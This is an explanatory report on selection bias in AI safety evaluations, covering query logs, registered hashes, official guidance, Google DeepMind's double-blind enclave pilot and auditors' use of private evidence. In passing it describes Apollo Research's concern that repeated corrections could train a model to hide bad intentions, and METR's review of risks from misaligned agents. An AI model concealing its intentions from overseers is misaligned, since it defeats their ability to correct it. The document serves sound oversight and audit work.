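Suppose a company reports that its panel graded 187 of 200 responses correctly. The panel might have a true accuracy of 93.5% and have been tested once, or it might be the highest-scoring of 16 panels that are all 90% accurate. An auditor who rechecks every verdict will count 187 correct in both cases. The expected bias from reporting the best of $K$ attempts is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_K$, and the auditor cannot determine $K$ from the final results.

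Repeating a test on the same items does little to reveal selection bias. If a developer chose a version of its model partly because it happened to suit those questions, that version would do well on them again. Repeating the test can still help an auditor check whether scores were reported accurately. The research group Epoch AI reran GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, on several leading models and found no significant differences from the developers' own scores. For GPT-5, OpenAI had reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. This is useful evidence that the developers did not misreport their results, although a test this imprecise could easily miss an exaggeration of three or four points.

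Fresh items give an unbiased score whatever $K$ was, but they are much less reliable for showing that the first score was inflated. If a company scores 16 panels on 200 responses and reports the best one, and each panel has a true accuracy of 90% and independent errors, an auditor who tests that panel on 200 fresh responses will find a statistically significant drop only about 31% of the time with a one-sided 5% test. With 2,000 fresh responses, the chance rises to just over half. It can't rise much further, because the company's original score is still based on only 200 responses.

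The number of attempts matters again if the company can ask for a fresh test each time it fails, because it will eventually pass one by luck.

### Records that would reveal the search

A log of every query to the hidden test set would give an auditor the missing count. The log below is an invented example for a company that needs a violation rate of at most 2% on 1,000 prompts.

| Query | System identifier | Purpose | Violation rate |
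|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7f3a | Release test | 3.1% |
| 2 | c902 | Release test | 2.6% |
| 3 | 18de | Release test | 2.9% |
| 4 | b45c | Release test | 1.9% |

Readers can see from the log that the system that passed with 1.9% was one of four versions, whose scores averaged 2.6% with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Without the log, they see only the passing score. If the versions' errors are independent, chance alone would produce about that much spread among four equally safe systems, so the pass may well be luck. If the versions mostly fail on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.75, chance would produce only half that spread, and some of the improvement is probably real. To decide between these explanations, the auditor also needs each version's result on each prompt.

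Whoever holds the hidden prompts should keep the log, since a company could leave failures out of its own. The log doesn't have to cover the company's private experiments. The company can try a thousand versions on development prompts without biasing the score on the hidden prompts, as long as it learns nothing about the hidden ones.

The system identifier should be a hash, a short string computed from the system's files. Any change to the files almost certainly changes the hash. If the company registers a hash of the weights, system prompt and filters before the test, an auditor with access to the released system's files can check whether they produce the same hash. A product name is not enough, because a company can update the system without changing its name.

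The company should also register a plan before scoring that specifies the hazards, the exclusions, the pass mark, the maximum number of attempts, and the rule for choosing which version to report. Reporting the first version that passes can give a very different result from reporting the last version tested, even from the same log. An auditor would also be able to use the plan to detect whether the company dropped a hazard with weak results after seeing the scores.

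An auditor cannot tell from these records why the developers changed the system between queries. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has proposed that outsiders review the reasons too. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), such a review would cover every branch point, added data set and changed environment in a training run, along with what the developers had seen and how they responded. Apollo worries that many reasonable corrections might together train a model to hide bad intentions, so it treats the cycle of noticing and correcting problems as an optimisation process. A record of these decisions would also let an auditor see whether scores on a safety test had influenced the next version.

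### What official guidance covers

Some of these records already appear in official guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The Network advises them to adjust any prompts or settings on different data from the data used for the final result, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in eliciting a model's capabilities.

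As a starting point, The Network suggests using two to five items for free exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It says evaluators should not look at the final evaluation items while tuning. With 200 labels, this leaves 40 to 60 for the score. It adds that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets matters more.

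The guidance also tells evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, the model version, the provider and the exact version of the test code. Logs should show whether a run was for debugging, development or the final test. The glossary describes registering a plan in advance as best practice. An evaluator who followed all this could give an auditor most of the information needed for a statistical correction. However, the guidance has no rule for reusing an evaluation set on the next model. It mainly concerns capability tests and excludes tests of safeguards and refusals, so applying it to a safety score goes beyond its stated scope.

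The US standards agency, NIST, released a first public draft of its own guidance in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and asks for comments by the end of March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes or summarises several of NIST's recommendations, including that evaluators document their protocol settings, track results, qualify their claims and consider reporting results for individual items as well as averages. NIST lists the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. Corrections such as RULER need item-level results for the versions evaluators rejected as well as the one they chose.

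The Princeton researchers want NIST to put more weight on repeated runs. They ran each task five times and found that an AI agent often succeeds on one run and fails on the next. Running one frozen system five times makes its average more precise, but testing five versions and reporting the best adds selection bias. If an audit report says only "five runs", readers can't tell which was done.

NIST has also begun to run its own tests with hidden data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that scores models on data sets their developers cannot access. The programme begins with models that process images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety video, so it does not yet cover chatbot safety.

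In the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories accept that they should evaluate models throughout their life cycle and keep assessing whether their safeguards work. The Network notes that Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 as also requiring developers to use up-to-date methods to bring out a model's full capabilities, for example by adapting prompts, tools and computing time.

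The duties of continuous assessment and thorough elicitation both increase the number of configurations a developer scores, which increases the potential for selection bias. The duty of internal validity is a reason to keep tuning data separate from test data, because a score inflated by selection is not a sound measurement even of the system under test. Reproducibility gives less protection against this bias, because a lucky result on fixed items is often easy to reproduce.

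### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

It is hard to keep a test sealed when one organisation owns the model and another owns the prompts. If the evaluator sends prompts through the developer's servers, the developer can read them. To run the model privately, the evaluator would need its weights, which developers almost never share for leading models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly.

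*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced Google DeepMind's attempt to solve this problem. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on reserve prompts from AILuminate that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The table shows who could see what in AVERI's test.

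| Item | Google | AVERI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Code that runs the model | Yes | In part | No |
| Test prompts and responses | No | Yes | No |
| Findings | A confidential report from AVERI | Yes | No score |

The test took place in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory even the operator cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the enclave protects both sides.

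1. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in memory.
2. The chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. Each side compares the signed hashes with those of the software it expects. It sends its encrypted weights or prompts only if they match.
4. Each side submits its code, and nothing runs until both have approved it. Either side may black out secret passages, but these may only call functions from an approved list that cannot send data out.
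5. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to the recipients that both sides agreed on.

The third step prevents one side from getting harmless software approved by the other and then running something else. The fourth lets AVERI approve code it cannot fully read, because a blacked-out passage that can only multiply matrices cannot copy the prompts to Google.

The pilot fell short of this design in two ways. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or restrict it to the approved list. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what software was running, and outsiders cannot rebuild parts of the operating system to check them. Trask and colleagues disclose both problems, and AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. Believing that Google could not see the prompts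 therefore still requires some trust in Google, though much less than sending them in plain text would.

Encryption does not prevent selection bias from repeated runs. If an evaluator tested 16 versions on the same hidden prompts and told the developer each score, the best score would have the same selection bias as on a public leaderboard. The majority-vote attack that Blum and Hardt describe also uses only scores. Double-blind testing makes runs easier to count because the evaluator must approve each one. The log should include interrupted runs, since whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off during a run.

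Information can also reach the developer through feedback. MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. If Google uses them to improve the model, the same prompts will no longer be an untouched test. More specific feedback is more useful for safety, but it also means the evaluator needs new prompts sooner.

Hidden prompts can also contain ambiguous requests or wrong labels, which neither Google nor outside researchers can point out without seeing them. AVERI's own staff judged the responses, so the quality of the result depends on their judgement as well as on which hazards the prompts covered. An independent group could review a random sample of the prompts and labels under the same secrecy rules.

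The pilot used a small model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor. Larger models would need a cluster of enclaves, which Trask and colleagues name as the next step. The encryption slows the computation by less than 5%. The main burden was the staff time for legal agreements and code review, which is a practical obstacle to running such a test for every release. The report on the pilot also describes no check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google serves to its customers. A registered hash could provide that check.

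### Evidence that only the auditor has seen

An auditor who has seen evidence but can't share it can still tell readers how much it mattered. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot study of the risks from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

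An auditor could make the same kind of statement about a company's private test logs. But if the redacted evidence is central to a conclusion, the statement can serve only as a warning that readers are relying on the auditor. Readers can judge the auditor's reasoning and track record, but they cannot repeat the analysis.

Private access can still improve an audit if the auditor is free to disagree. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private evidence it used, including the survey questions, some internal monitoring results and five passages missing from the public version. Readers who can't see this evidence at least know what METR examined.

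Most outside testers have much less access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days instead of weeks before a release, and they often share a single connection with a usage cap. Developers grant this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". Such a tester may find it hard to demand a list of failed versions, let alone permission to rerun the tuning.

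MINT Research reports that an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and to publish summaries. The EU code already requires its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

An auditor could publish a summary that lets readers estimate selection bias without disclosing trade secrets such as prompts or weights. Suppose the auditor reports that a company tried 16 grader panels on the same 200 responses, that the best panel scored 94%, and that any two panels differed in correctness on about 9 responses. Readers could calculate that the 94% may be almost two points too high.
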